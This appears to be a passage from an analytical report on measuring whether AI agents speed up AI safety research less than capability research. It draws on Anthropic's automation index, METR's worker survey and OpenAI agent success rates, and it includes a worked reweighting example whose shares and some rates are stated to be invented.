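Anthropic has published one company-wide measure, its R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. This share covers all of Anthropic's AI research. Splitting it by team wouldn't measure speedup, because an assistant can save people a lot of time without leading anything. Differences between teams could also reflect policy, since people may be reluctant to let a model lead research into its own safety even where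 it could do the work.

### What workers report

Surveys can cover both fields with the same questions, which no benchmark can do yet. In the METR survey of 349 technical workers mentioned earlier, which ran from February to April 2026, the median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The reported gain in value was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because it includes the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier.

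METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views on AI.

The survey compares groups by how much they use AI, how long they have used it, which tools they use and whether they work at a startup, but it doesn't compare safety researchers with capability researchers. The closest group to safety researchers is METR's own staff, who reported the smallest gains in value. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff lower their estimates because they know how unreliable such estimates are. Other possible explanations are that they do different tasks or have less scope to switch to tasks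 where AI helps most. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that AI helps safety research less.

If everyone overstates their speedup by the same factor, the error cancels when a survey compares fields by dividing one field's speedup by the other's. But if safety researchers have read more of METR's work than capability researchers have, and have lowered their estimates as a result, the survey would show a gap in favour of capability research even if none exists.

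METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, surveying enough people, and giving managers or productivity researchers priority over individual staff. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

### What each source holds equal

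The table shows which properties would be equal if someone compared safety and capability research using the published figures from each source.

| Source | Length | Difficulty | Structure | Verifiability | Familiarity | Training-data coverage | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paired test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant, as the agent works alone | Nearly, as only names and text differ | Probably |
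| OpenAI's success rates | Roughly, in bands of estimated time | No | Partly, by kind of work | Partly, as unclear outcomes are left out | No | No | No |
| METR on Anthropic | No | No | No | No, as it covers only well-specified capability work | No | No | No |
| METR's survey | No | No | Partly, as it recorded time by activity | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's index | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

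The paired test controls for almost everything but covers little of real safety research, while the other four comparisons cover a lot of real work with very few controls. The comparison based on OpenAI's success rates is the easiest of these to improve, because its tasks are already sorted by kind of work.

### Reweighting by kind of work

Suppose OpenAI published its agents' success rates for safety and capability requests separately, and they were 40% and 56%. Some of the 16-point difference might arise because the two fields ask for different things, and we could estimate how much if we knew what each field asks for. The success rates in this table are OpenAI's, and the shares are invented.

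| Kind of work | Success rate | Share of capability requests | Share of safety requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 30% | 10% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 25% | 25% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Building training and test environments | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 20% | 5% |

Weighting the success rate for each kind of work by its share of a field's requests gives the rate one would expect if agents did equally well in both fields on each kind of work. This expected rate is 55% for capability research and 45% for safety research. As in the earlier decomposition of the speedup gap, the difference is the part due to the mix of work, which accounts for 10 of the 16 points and leaves a remainder of 6. Most of the 10 points arise because capability researchers ask for a lot of monitoring, where agents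 do well, while half of the safety requests are for environments, where agents do badly.

This correction is only partial, because OpenAI's rates already include the safety requests. If there were six capability requests for every safety request, safety researchers would still make five in eight of the requests for environments, so the 29% rate would mostly reflect how agents do on safety work. Some of the difference between the fields would then be counted as a difference in the mix of work. Separate rates for each field and kind of work would solve this. The invented rates below are consistent with everything so far.

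| Kind of work | Capability success rate | Safety success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 76% |
| Answering technical questions | 73% | 66% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 30% |
| Building training and test environments | 37% | 24% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 20% |

Giving both fields the safety mix lowers the capability rate from 56% to 49% and leaves the safety rate at 40%, so the remaining gap is 9 points rather than 6. Giving both the capability mix leaves a gap of about 5 points, because few capability requests are for environments, where the two rates differ most. The 9-point gap is closest to what a matched study measures, because it compares the fields on the work that safety researchers do.

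Success rates alone don't determine the speedup gap. For a four-hour task with 30 minutes spent instructing the agent and checking its work, the earlier formula converts the raw success rates of 56% and 40% into speedups of 1.77 and 1.38, a gap of 1.28. Reweighting to the safety mix reduces the gap to 1.14. But if checking takes an hour on the safety task and ten minutes on the capability task, the reweighted gap rises to 1.47. Reweighting can't correct for this difference, because success rates don't measure checking time.

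The categories used for reweighting also have to be narrow. Epoch AI's Run phase includes both monitoring and launching training runs, but agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring. If one field mostly monitors runs and the other mostly launches them, reweighting by phase would leave a large false difference between the fields.

Task length is another problem, because OpenAI's headline figures break down success by estimated time and by kind of work, but not by both together. If monitoring tasks tend to be short, part of their 79% success rate comes from their length. A researcher would need one table that sorts tasks by field, length and kind of work, and some of its cells would be nearly empty. OpenAI left any point with fewer than 50 sessions out of its September chart of success rates. If only 5% of safety requests involve inference code, it would take 1,000 safety sessions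 in each length band to reach that minimum for inference code.
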